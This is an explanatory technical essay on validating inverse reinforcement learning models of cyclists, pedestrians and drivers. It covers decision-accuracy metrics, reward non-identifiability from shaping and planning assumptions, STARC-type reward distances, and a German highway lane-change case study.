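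Another way to label a path is to compare it with the paths of people who had nobody in their way. *Identification of evasive manoeuvres in traffic interactions and conflicts* (2022) places the start of an evasive action at the moment when a path no longer resembles any path in a reference set of unhindered movement. This avoids a single cut-off for speed or sideways movement, but researchers still have to define resemblance. The method worked well when road users arrived unhindered but failed when something had already disturbed their movement. This is a serious limitation for safety research because traffic conflicts were more frequent in those disturbed encounters.

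### Scoring the decisions

Like next-action accuracy, decision-level accuracy can mislead when one choice is much more common than the others. Suppose that cyclists braked in 80 of 100 test encounters and swerved in 20. A model that always predicts braking is 80 per cent accurate. A second model that correctly predicts 62 of the braking cases and 16 of the swerving cases is only 78 per cent accurate, even though it predicts most of the swerves and the first model predicts none.

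A confusion matrix shows the difference. It has a row for each recorded decision and a column for each simulated one, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal. For the model that scores 78 per cent, the matrix is:

| | Model brakes | Model swerves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist braked | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Cyclist swerved | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each recorded decision. With K possible decisions, it is:

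balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σ (correct cases of decision k / recorded cases of decision k)

The model in the matrix gets (62/80 + 16/20) / 2, or 79 per cent. The model that always predicts braking gets (80/80 + 0/20) / 2, or 50 per cent, which coin-flipping would also achieve on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the accuracy, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the model made each decision equally often but without regard to the encounter. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the model in the matrix, pₑ is 0.80 × 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.34 = 0.596, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or about 0.46. For the model that always predicts braking, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.80, so kappa is 0.

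Unlike balanced accuracy, kappa depends on how often people make each decision. If half of the cyclists had swerved and the model had recognised each decision as accurately as before, its balanced accuracy would still be 79 per cent, but its kappa would rise from 0.46 to about 0.58. Kappas from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the mix of decisions is similar in both. But balanced accuracy gives each swerve in the example four times the weight of each braking case, so a few mislabelled swerves can change the score a lot.

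These measures also distinguish getting individual decisions right from getting their overall frequency right. Wang (2026) simulated pedestrians and vehicles that adapt to each other, and the simulations reproduced yielding and closely matched patterns in recordings of real traffic. Matching patterns is useful for traffic simulation, but it is a weaker result than matching each decision. If real pedestrians yield in 40 per cent of encounters, a model that yields at random 40 per cent of the time has the right frequency, but it makes the right decision in only 52 per cent of encounters and its kappa is 0.

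### Swerving and braking in recorded close encounters

Traffic engineers at the University of British Columbia have built several simulations of close encounters and compared the simulated evasive actions with those in video recordings. They also use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the spot where two paths cross and the other reaching it. If a pedestrian clears the spot after 4 seconds and a car reaches it after 5.5 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds. Unlike time to collision, which is projected from current velocities, post-encroachment time measures how close the encounter turned out to be.

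Post-encroachment time cannot replace a decision label, because it does not record who went first. If the real pedestrian crosses first and the car reaches the spot 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian has left it, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds. It is also 1.5 seconds if the simulated pedestrian lets the car go first and reaches the spot 1.5 seconds after the car has left. The error is then zero even though the order of passing is reversed. Giving the time a minus sign whenever the car goes first solves the problem, because the error becomes 3 seconds.

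The British Columbia studies use computer-vision software to extract the paths from video, and deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to find policies for the learned rewards. Most of them compare a single-agent model, which treats the other road user as part of the surroundings, with a multi-agent model, in which both road users pursue rewards and respond to each other.

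Mah'd Alsaleh applied this method to cyclists and pedestrians in three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York. The multi-agent model requires an assumption about how two people settle on compatible actions, and the thesis compared two such assumptions. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's policy is the best response to the other's. In a logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium, people usually choose good responses but sometimes choose worse ones, and they are less likely to choose a response the more reward it loses. The single-agent reward functions failed to capture how people adjust to each other, which is consistent with the multi-agent model predicting evasive actions better.

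*Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nasernejad, 2021) examines near misses at a congested intersection in Shanghai. The single-agent model learned the pedestrian's reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can fit curved relationships without a fixed formula. The multi-agent model used adversarial IRL for both the pedestrian and the vehicle. The abstract describes the predictions of swerving and speed changes as highly accurate but gives no figures. Alozi's review reports that the single-agent model predicted pedestrians' evasive actions with 75 to 77 per cent accuracy, and the later multi-agent model with 81 per cent. Nasernejad, Sayed and Alsaleh (2022) also found that the multi-agent model predicted post-encroachment time better.

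An improvement of 4 to 6 percentage points is modest. If researchers tested the two models on separate sets of encounters, they would need about 500 in each set for a 5-point difference to be statistically significant at the usual level. Testing both models on the same encounters would reduce that number. We also can't tell how much better either model does than always guessing the same action without knowing how often each evasive action occurred.

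Studies of motorcycles support the same conclusion. Andrade Lanzaro (2021), in *Modelling motorcyclist-pedestrian interactions using inverse reinforcement learning*, compared two models using video from a busy Shanghai intersection. The single-agent model simulated only the motorcyclist and took the pedestrian's behaviour as known throughout, while the multi-agent model simulated both. The multi-agent model predicted paths and evasive actions better, even though it was given less information about the pedestrian. Both models predicted post-encroachment time reasonably well, so a model can predict roughly how close an encounter will be while being worse at predicting how people avoid a collision. Lanzaro, Sayed and Alsaleh (2022), in *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses*, again found that the multi-agent model predicted evasive actions better.

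The agreement between these studies is encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of simulating both people. In the Shanghai comparisons, the single-agent models used a Gaussian process and the multi-agent models used adversarial IRL, so the reward-learning method changed along with the number of agents. The recordings were also of traffic conflicts, so they contain more about how people get out of a close call than about how they avoid one by waiting early.

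#### Encounters with automated vehicles

Alozi's study covers a wider range of encounters and includes the full confusion matrices. It used 1,392 hours of sensor data from automated vehicles, containing 7,514 encounters with pedestrians and 1,246 with cyclists. Alozi learned the reward functions using maximum-entropy IRL, with a neural network representing the reward. He randomly assigned 70 per cent of the encounters to training and the rest to testing.

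When the person and the vehicle moved in the same or opposite directions, the test compared the four evasive-action categories. Alozi reports the accuracies, and the other values in the table follow from the published counts.

| | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Test encounters | 1,168 | 224 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 82% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the most common action | 29% | 37% |
| Balanced accuracy | 83% | 77% |
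| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The model is far better than a constant guess, and the high kappas show that the accuracies do not come from one dominant category. It is weakest at recognising when people do nothing. It simulated an evasive action for 13 of the 30 cyclists who changed neither speed nor direction, and for 45 of the 173 pedestrians who did nothing. A traffic simulation built on these policies would tend to show people reacting to automated vehicles when real people would have carried on.

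The cyclist results also show that merging categories can raise accuracy while making it less informative. When the same predictions are scored only on whether the cyclist took any evasive action, accuracy rises from 82 to 92 per cent. But a model that always predicts an evasive action would be right in 87 per cent of cases, and kappa falls from 0.74 to 0.59.

Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from these numbers. Alozi describes giving the policy states from the recorded paths and simulating the action taken. If the policy received a new recorded state at every step, its errors could not build up, and the result is closer to next-action accuracy than to the outcome of a free rollout. Alozi also excluded encounters in which the vehicle took evasive action and the person did not. In some of those, the two cooperate successfully, and the cyclist holds a steady course because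 the vehicle is making room.

For crossing and turning encounters, Alozi compared post-encroachment times instead. The mean absolute error was 0.45 seconds for pedestrians and 0.33 seconds for cyclists, or about 17 and 12 per cent. The journal version, *How do active road users act around autonomous vehicles?* (Alozi and Hussein, 2024), gives the same percentages. In all of these encounters, the person passed before the vehicle, with a gap of at most 5 seconds, so a model in which the simulated person always goes first would never get the order wrong.

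*Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* (2024) used the multi-agent adversarial method to study cooperation between pedestrians and automated vehicles in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It modelled their encounters and compared simulated with real paths in terms of swerving, accelerating and decelerating. It found that vehicles and pedestrians competed most in Las Vegas and least in Singapore, and concluded that yielding to pedestrians reduces competition. The abstract gives no accuracy for the evasive actions. Because the conclusion concerns who gives way, decision-level accuracy in each city would be more useful than an average path error. A single accuracy for all four cities could hide the fact that a model yields too often in Las Vegas and too rarely in Singapore.

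A decision label implies that the person made a decision, which is doubtful for someone looking at a phone. Alsharif (2023), in *A comparative analysis of distracted and non-distracted pedestrian dynamics in urban intersections*, applied the same multi-agent method to two intersections in Vancouver. Distracted pedestrians rarely yielded to vehicles or changed direction, which Alsharif takes as a sign that they were mostly unaware of their surroundings. The model also performed worse for them than for attentive pedestrians. A distracted pedestrian who walks in front of a car gets the same label, "went first", as an attentive one who judged the gap to be long enough. A model could match both labels by learning that pedestrians care little about danger, even though one of them had not seen the car.

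## The case that reproducing behaviour does not validate the reward

A reward function that gives zero for everything makes every policy optimal, because every action earns the same. If we assume that people act optimally, this reward function fits a cyclist who swerves, a cyclist who brakes and a cyclist who rides straight into a pedestrian. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the IRL problem in 2000 and recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their proposal to choose a reward function under which the recorded policy beats every alternative by a margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, but it is only a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit, and no recording shows that a person's own reward function has a large margin.

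A rollout would expose the all-zero reward too, since an agent with nothing to gain might do anything. The sceptics' argument is about reward functions that do make the recorded behaviour the best option. Trajectory distance and decision accuracy depend only on behaviour, so two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour get the same score, on held-out encounters as well as in training. A perfect score therefore shows that the learned reward reproduces the person's behaviour, but not that it is the person's own reward.

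### Shaping a reward without changing the behaviour

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way to produce such reward functions in 1999. Potential-based shaping picks any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. After discounting, these terms cancel along a path of T steps, and the total changes only by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the change is −Φ(s₀) for every path from s₀, so the best option stays the best. The extra term that Fu and colleagues used is of this kind.

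Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent in state A can "go" to state B, from which it moves on to a goal worth 1, or "stay", which ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. If Φ is 5 at B and 0 everywhere else, the shaped rewards are 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 for going from A to B and 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 for moving from B to the goal.

| | Original rewards | Shaped table |
|---|---|---|
| "Go" at A | 0 | 5 |
| Moving from B to the goal | 1 | −4 |
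| "Stay" at A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total for going | 1 | 1 |
| Best choice at A | Go | Go |
| Total for going if "go" now ends the episode with nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Best choice at A after this change | Stay | Go |

Both sets of rewards produce the same choice until the environment changes. The 5 was given early for reward that would come from B onwards, but the table assigns it to the action of going. Someone who still had the formula could recalculate the shaping term for the new outcome, get zero, and make the right choice. That isn't possible with a table learned from behaviour alone, because it doesn't record how the 5 was calculated.

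In traffic, the shaped table would give a pedestrian a reward for stepping off the kerb and an offsetting penalty in the middle of the road. The simulated pedestrian would cross whenever real pedestrians cross. But if the city built a traffic island in the middle, the simulated pedestrian would walk out to it and stop there.

### How much the planning model leaves open

How much behaviour reveals about the reward depends on the planning model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses this dependence for the three models that most IRL methods use. Its results describe the most that any method could learn from unlimited data, so a better algorithm cannot exceed these limits.

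The simplest model assumes that the person always acts optimally. If the person always goes, we learn only that going is worth more than staying. A total reward of 0.6 for going fits this behaviour as well as a total of 100. Except in trivial environments, optimal behaviour shows which policies are best but not how the others rank.

A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best total reward available after that action and β controls how reliably the agent picks the better option. With β = 1, the agent in the example goes in 62 per cent of episodes. Since β is known, we can infer from this percentage that going is worth 0.5 more than staying, so we learn more from occasional mistakes than we would from perfect choices. But the percentage is the same for the original rewards and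 the shaped table. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour never distinguishes rewards that differ only by shaping, and that the same holds for the maximum causal entropy model, a step-by-step relative of the model that Ziebart and colleagues used.

This is because these policies depend only on differences in value between the available actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Economists who estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices have the same problem, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result through both fields. One solution is to use a convention to pick a single reward function. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement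 Learning* (2025) estimates the least-squares member of the set of reward functions compatible with the behaviour. This gives the estimate a well-defined target, but one set by convention, so the person's own reward function may be a different member of the set.

Behaviour also doesn't show how a reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a pedestrian values waiting at 0.8 and steps out in front of cars that yield half the time. One reward function gives 2 if the car yields and 0 if it doesn't, and another gives the reverse. Stepping out is worth 1 on average under both, which is more than waiting, so both predict that the pedestrian crosses. If every car were automated and always yielded, stepping out would be worth 2 under the first function and 0 under the second, and their predictions would differ.

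These results support testing by rollout under some conditions. If the person is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the researcher uses the right model, any reward function that fits perfectly ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. The remaining ambiguity is then harmless as long as the environment and the discount stay the same. Skalse and Abate also prove that this guarantee disappears if the environment's response to actions changes in even one state. Tests are still needed to find out whether learned rewards actually fail in changed environments.

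#### Ambiguity from limited data

Shaping leaves the reward ambiguous even with unlimited data from one environment. Real recordings add another ambiguity because they don't contain every situation. Suppose every pedestrian in the recordings walks on the right-hand side of the path, as the cyclist sees it. One reward function subtracts 10 whenever the cyclist comes within a metre of a pedestrian. Another subtracts 10 whenever the cyclist is in the right half of the path. In an encounter, both make the cyclist pass on the left, so they regenerate the same rides.

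Held-out encounters from the same path don't help, because the pedestrians in them keep right too. A single pedestrian on the left would reveal the difference, since the agent that keeps left would ride into that person. A recording of an empty path would also help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that, apart from shaping, behaviour leaves the reward undetermined for any event the optimal policy never produces.

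More varied data can remove this ambiguity, and data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity due to shaping. In the two-state example, watching the same person after "go" stopped leading to B would rule out the shaped table. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that environments whose dynamics differ enough guarantee that a reward will transfer, even if they do not identify it completely. The proof requires the transition matrices, which give the probability of each next state, to be linearly independent. A random split of recordings from one intersection does not provide this variety.

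### Any reward fits some way of planning

So far, we have assumed that the researcher knows how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They treat a person as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, their name for the planning model. The observed policy is p(R). They also assume that the observer knows the full policy and can predict every action, so their argument starts from a perfect score on held-out encounters.

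Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and always output the policy. Other pairs are less obviously empty. Consider these explanations of a cyclist who avoids pedestrians:

| Reward function | Planner | Why the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid pedestrians | Plans well | The ordinary explanation |
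| Hit pedestrians | Plans as badly as possible | Reversing both the reward and the planner cancels out |
| Zero for everything | Ignores the reward | The planner already contains the behaviour |
| 1 for whatever the cyclist in fact does, 0 otherwise | Takes the highest immediate reward | The reward already contains the behaviour |

All four pairs regenerate every ride exactly. The last pair is effectively behaviour cloning, because its "reward" only lists the actions taken. A researcher who tested it by rollout would report zero path distance and perfect decision accuracy.

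Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward. Any program that produces a pair that fits can also produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward. Turning the policy into one of the empty pairs takes only a few more instructions, so the empty pairs are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity cannot rule out the cyclist who wants to hit people.

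They also argue that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. This step is a conjecture, supported by examples from psychology. The formal results depend on a programming language in which the conversions are short, and it is an open question which languages count as reasonable.

Unlike the ambiguity from shaping, this one may remain even if we watch the person in more environments, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward fits the behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

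Researchers fix the planning model before learning the reward, which rules out the reversed and empty planners. Nobody in traffic research seriously proposes, for example, that cyclists try to hit pedestrians and fail. The theorem still matters for validation because it shows that the reward selected depends partly on the planning model. A rollout with the same planning model tests the reward and planner together, so it cannot reveal that their errors cancel out.

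### When the planning model is slightly wrong

Even a plausible planning model can make a wrong reward reproduce the behaviour. The person described earlier goes in 62 per cent of episodes and does not discount. A researcher who wrongly assumes a discount of 0.9 could learn a reward of 10 for going at A and −10 for moving on from B. The total for going is then 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so rollouts with a discount of 0.9 reproduce the 62 per cent exactly. But without discounting, as the person actually plans, the total is zero and staying is better, so the agent would go in only 38 per cent of episodes. The same problem can occur even with an assumed discount of 0.999, because rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 also give a total of 1.

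Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. For each standard planning model, they asked which errors in the model still allow the right conclusions about the reward:

- The optimal model tolerates no errors at all.
- The Boltzmann model still finds the best policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. To rank all policies correctly, it tolerates only a wrong value of β.
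- The maximum causal entropy model also ranks policies correctly only if the error is in its equivalent of β.

None of them is robust to even slight errors in the discount or in the assumed response of the environment to actions. In traffic, that response includes what other road users do, so a replayed pedestrian who never reacts is an error of this kind.

Close agreement in behaviour doesn't guarantee a similar reward either. Suppose going is worth 0.02 more than staying under one reward function and 0.02 less under another. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent would go in 50.5 per cent of episodes under the first and 49.5 per cent under the second. The behaviour differs by only one percentage point, although the preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that every planning model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this problem, but they note that their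 proof relies on rewards very close to zero. The rewards of people who care strongly about not being hit by a car are probably not that small.

These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the behaviour, but not that a learning algorithm will choose it. A reward function with four or five road features usually cannot represent values like 1,000 and −1,000 that almost cancel. But restricting the features can distort the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that a learned reward can absorb whatever the model's states leave out, including people's beliefs and constraints. For example, if the model doesn't include a hedge that blocks the view, cyclists who slow down beside it will appear to dislike speed at that spot.

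The experimental evidence is more encouraging than the worst case. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong planning model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves.

#### People who change their minds

People's discounting probably differs from the standard assumption in form as well as in size. IRL methods almost always assume exponential discounting, which applies the same factor γ at every step. Psychological experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward after a delay of t a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym membership, where buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0.

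With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. What the person does depends on how they handle this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys the membership.

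All three have the same reward function and discounting. A researcher who assumed exponential discounting and saw the naive person waste the fee could explain it as a mistake, or conclude that the person likes buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments, behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to predict what the same person would do under a different kind of discounting. The exception is when both kinds give the same relative weight to the next step.

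### Comparing reward functions directly

Instead of comparing behaviour, one can compare the learned reward function with the true one. A useful measure must ignore differences that cannot affect choices and count those that can. Mean squared difference does not do this. In the two-state example, it is (25 + 25 + 0) / 3 = 16.7 between the original rewards and the shaped table, although both lead to the same choice. Raising the reward for staying from 0.5 to 1.1 gives a mean squared difference of only 0.12, but it reverses the choice.

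Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), one of three such measures. It adjusts each reward using averages over randomly drawn states and actions to cancel any shaping, then measures how strongly the adjusted rewards correlate. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling all rewards makes no difference. A small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward instead.

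EPIC ignores how the environment works, so transitions that can never happen may affect its averages. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses information about which transitions can follow from each state. This means it can track the worst-case loss more closely, but Skalse and Abate point out that Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on that loss.

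Skalse, Abate and co-authors developed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of measures with stronger guarantees. A STARC measure removes shaping and the spread of rewards over outcomes, divides by the size of what remains, and then calculates a distance. One way to do the first step is to choose any policy and calculate V(s), the total reward that it collects from each state onwards. Each reward then becomes the average over possible next states of:

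R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

For the policy that always goes, V is 1 at both A and B under the original rewards, and 1 at A and −4 at B under the shaped table. For going at A, the formula gives 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 with the original rewards and 5 − 1 − 4 = 0 with the shaped table. With either set of rewards, it gives 0 for moving on from B and −0.5 for staying. The standardised rewards are identical, so their distance is zero.

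If "go" ends the episode instead, V at A becomes 0 under the original rewards and 5 under the shaped table. Staying then has a standardised reward of 0.5 under the original rewards and −4.5 under the shaped table, while going has zero under both. After division by size, the rewards for staying become 1 and −1. The distance is now 1, the maximum on a common version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1. The same pair of reward functions can therefore be equivalent in one environment and opposite in another, and a STARC distance is meaningful only for a stated environment and discount.

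The guarantee concerns regret, the true reward lost by following one policy instead of another. Let J₁(π) be the expected total that policy π earns under the true reward R₁, and J₂(π) the total under the learned reward R₂. If the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

U is a constant for the environment, and the term in brackets is the range of total reward that policies can earn. A small distance d therefore guarantees a small loss. STARC also has a matching lower bound, so if the distance is large, switching between some pair of policies would greatly reduce the true reward without reducing the learned one. The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

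All three measures need a known reference reward, and nobody has one for a cyclist on a shared path. Researchers can still compare two learned rewards. Kim and colleagues did this with correlations and found that the rewards stayed similar across two methods while accuracy rose, but they did not treat the learned reward as an identifiable true reward. Two methods that share a wrong assumption could learn similar rewards that are both wrong.

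### Recovering a reward that the researcher wrote

Direct comparison is therefore mostly limited to synthetic tests, where IRL must recover a known reward from the behaviour of a simulated expert trained on that reward. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test in three simulated multi-agent environments. In one, four cars drive through a junction, and each car receives 2 for reaching its destination and −4 for a collision. The others are a game in which two players collect gems and a cooperative cooking game.

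The method learns the value of each agent's actions, averaged over the other agents' likely actions, and derives a reward from those values. At the junction, its agents averaged 1.71 on the true reward, close to the experts' 1.72. The closest competing method earned 0.31, and behaviour cloning earned −0.14. In the cooking game, which was harder, the agents earned 13.23 compared with the experts' 24.3.

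Haynam and colleagues knew the true rewards, so they could measure error in both the behaviour and the reward. Their method's behaviour error was 20 to 66 times lower than that of competing methods, and its reward error was 3 to 300 times lower. This gives some support to testing by rollout, since the method that copied the experts best also recovered their rewards best. But the range for reward error is much wider, so the improvement in behaviour is a poor guide to how much the reward improved.

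The reward error was also a plain mean squared error, which, as the two-state example showed, penalises harmless shaping and can miss a small difference that reverses a choice. A STARC distance would have been more informative. The experts were also artificial agents, and Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases that their planning model cannot capture. A recovery test shows that a method can find the reward when its assumptions roughly hold, but not that they hold for cyclists.

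### When the true reward may not matter

A traffic engineer might reply that none of this matters if a model only has to predict how cyclists and pedestrians will behave on the same path next month, since any reward function that reproduces their behaviour will do. Skalse and Abate agree that someone who uses IRL for imitation doesn't need to know the true preferences of the person being imitated, and their theorems show that shaping does no harm in an unchanged environment. For example, using the shaped table to predict choices at A would never cause a mistake.

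*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) offers a more careful version of this reply. It aims only to preserve how agents respond to one another, not to recover the exact reward. For encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, this would mean learning a reward that makes the simulated pedestrian react correctly to whatever the vehicle does. Even this weaker goal can be impossible to achieve if the recordings show only one fixed pair of policies. If drivers always behave in the same way, the recordings may not reveal how pedestrians would react to a vehicle that behaves differently.

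The reply also applies to only some of the reasons for learning a reward. Ng and Russell gave two reasons, which were to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave successfully. An engineer who wants a realistic simulated cyclist can often ignore the ambiguity, but it matters to a psychologist who wants to know what a person cares about, or to a traffic researcher who reads the learned weights as evidence that pedestrians in one city mind delay more than those in another. Shaping can change the reward for a single step without changing any choice, so comparing weights between cities requires assumptions that a good rollout score does not test.

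Even when the reward is used only for prediction, a situation counts as familiar only if the recordings cover the states the simulated agent reaches. A rollout that drifts half a metre off course may reach states where the recorded behaviour provides almost no evidence about the reward. An agent that learned "keep left" would predict next month's rides perfectly until a pedestrian walked on the left.

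## Does a small path error mean the behaviour is right?

The sceptics' argument assumes that the simulation has reproduced the recorded behaviour. Researchers first have to establish this, and path distance and decision accuracy can lead to different conclusions. Siebinga and colleagues describe a highway case similar to the invented example of the cyclist, in which a simulated car hits a vehicle in the next lane after straying only slightly from the recorded path. If two cars, each 2 metres wide, drive side by side in the middle of 4-metre lanes, the gap between them is 2 metres. A simulated driver who drifts steadily sideways and touches the other car after five seconds has an average error of 1 metre. A driver who keeps to the recorded line but stays 5 metres too far back has an average error of 5 metres, yet may not endanger anyone.

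### Simulated lane changes on German highways

Siebinga and colleagues propose testing a model's tactical behaviour first and its operational behaviour second. The first stage sorts every simulation into one of several manoeuvres and checks whether people make that manoeuvre in the same situation. The second stage takes each manoeuvre separately and compares the model with real drivers on measures from driving research, such as the gap to the car ahead. Crashes are excluded from the second stage because, if no driver crashed, it doesn't matter how realistic the model's crash is.

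They tried this procedure on a reward function from an earlier design for an automated vehicle that predicts how human drivers will respond to it. The designers had not checked the driver model against real traffic. The reward has four terms:

R = θ₁(v − v*)² + θ₂ exp(−c(y − y_lane)²) + θ₃ exp(−c(y − y_edge)²) + θ₄ C(x, y)

The first term depends on how far the speed v is from the driver's desired speed v*. The second depends on how close the car's sideways position y is to the middle of a lane, and the third on how close it is to the edge of the road. C is a bell-shaped function that peaks at the centre of another vehicle. It has a standard deviation of 1.4 metres across the road and is at least ten times as long in the direction of travel. It does not depend on speed, so a car 15 metres ahead counts the same whether braking or pulling away. The researchers fixed the shape of each term in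 advance and learned the four weights θ.

The study used only lane changes to the left. German drivers must move back to the right lane when it is free, and the reward has no term for this rule. Of the 5,581 lane changes, 3,279 gave a usable reward function. In 97 per cent of the failures, the algorithm seemed to be pushing θ₁ towards a positive value, which would mean that drivers like to be far from their desired speed. This may be because the desired speed was set to each driver's highest recorded speed, which people in heavy traffic often can't maintain.

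The first stage checked for a collision, then for leaving the road, then for a lane change, and labelled everything else as car following. If an agent changed lane and then crashed, its behaviour was therefore labelled as a collision.

| What happened in the simulation | Agents | Share of agents | Share of recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
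| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

The method reproduced only 24 per cent of the original 5,581 lane changes, if we include those for which learning failed. The test reused the training scenes, so good results would not have shown that the rewards work in new encounters. Bad results are more informative, because we expect new encounters to be harder. However, each reward was learned from a single lane change, and more data per driver might have helped a little.

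#### How learning made crashes more likely

The researchers replayed a random sample of the simulations to find out why the agents behaved so differently from the drivers. Many of the agents that crashed had learned from a driver who moved into the left lane close to another car, where C is high. Because the shape of C was fixed, only a low collision weight could explain this move.

A simplified example shows how a low weight can cause a crash. Suppose that changing lane gains the driver 1 unit of reward through higher speed but raises C from 0.1 to 0.9. If w is the size of the collision penalty, the move is worthwhile only if 0.8w is less than 1, so learning from a driver who changes lane has to put w below 1.25. The agent then approaches a slow truck in its own lane. Braking would lose 2 units of speed reward and prevent the same rise in C, so the agent would brake only if w were above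 2.5. It doesn't change lane either, because it plans only a fifth of a second ahead and the gain in speed comes later, while the penalty starts at once. The agent therefore keeps going and hits the truck, which the driver avoided.

Siebinga and colleagues mainly blame the collision term. They would have expected it to cause badly timed lane changes even with hand-chosen weights, and the learned weights made the problem worse because they led to collisions. They recommend replacing distance in the collision term with a measure that drivers are known to respond to, such as time to collision.

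#### The right manoeuvre with too little room

The second stage compared the agents that changed lane with the drivers they had learned from. It used inverse time to collision, which is the closing speed divided by the gap to the car ahead. When both cars travel at the same speed, this measure is zero, whereas time to collision is infinite. At the moment of changing lane, inverse time to collision averaged 0.47 per second for the agents and 0.19 for the drivers, equivalent to times to collision of about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds. The time gap, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed, averaged 0.85 seconds for the agents and 1.05 for the drivers.

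Both differences are statistically significant across 1,076 pairs, but the two groups overlap a lot. The reported effect size for inverse time to collision is 0.30, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 per second, far larger than either average. A minority of very late lane changes probably accounts for much of the difference. A test that only checked whether the agent changed lanes would have passed all of these agents, including the ones that nearly hit the car in front.

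The agents that stayed in their lane also drove unlike people. Drivers who follow another car usually drop back and close up again around a preferred gap, but most of the agents closed in and tailgated.

#### What the 40 per cent depends on

The first-stage result also depends on the choice of encounters. All the recorded drivers changed lane, so an agent that always moved left without crashing would have scored 100 per cent. The test could detect agents that changed lane too rarely, but not ones that did so too often.

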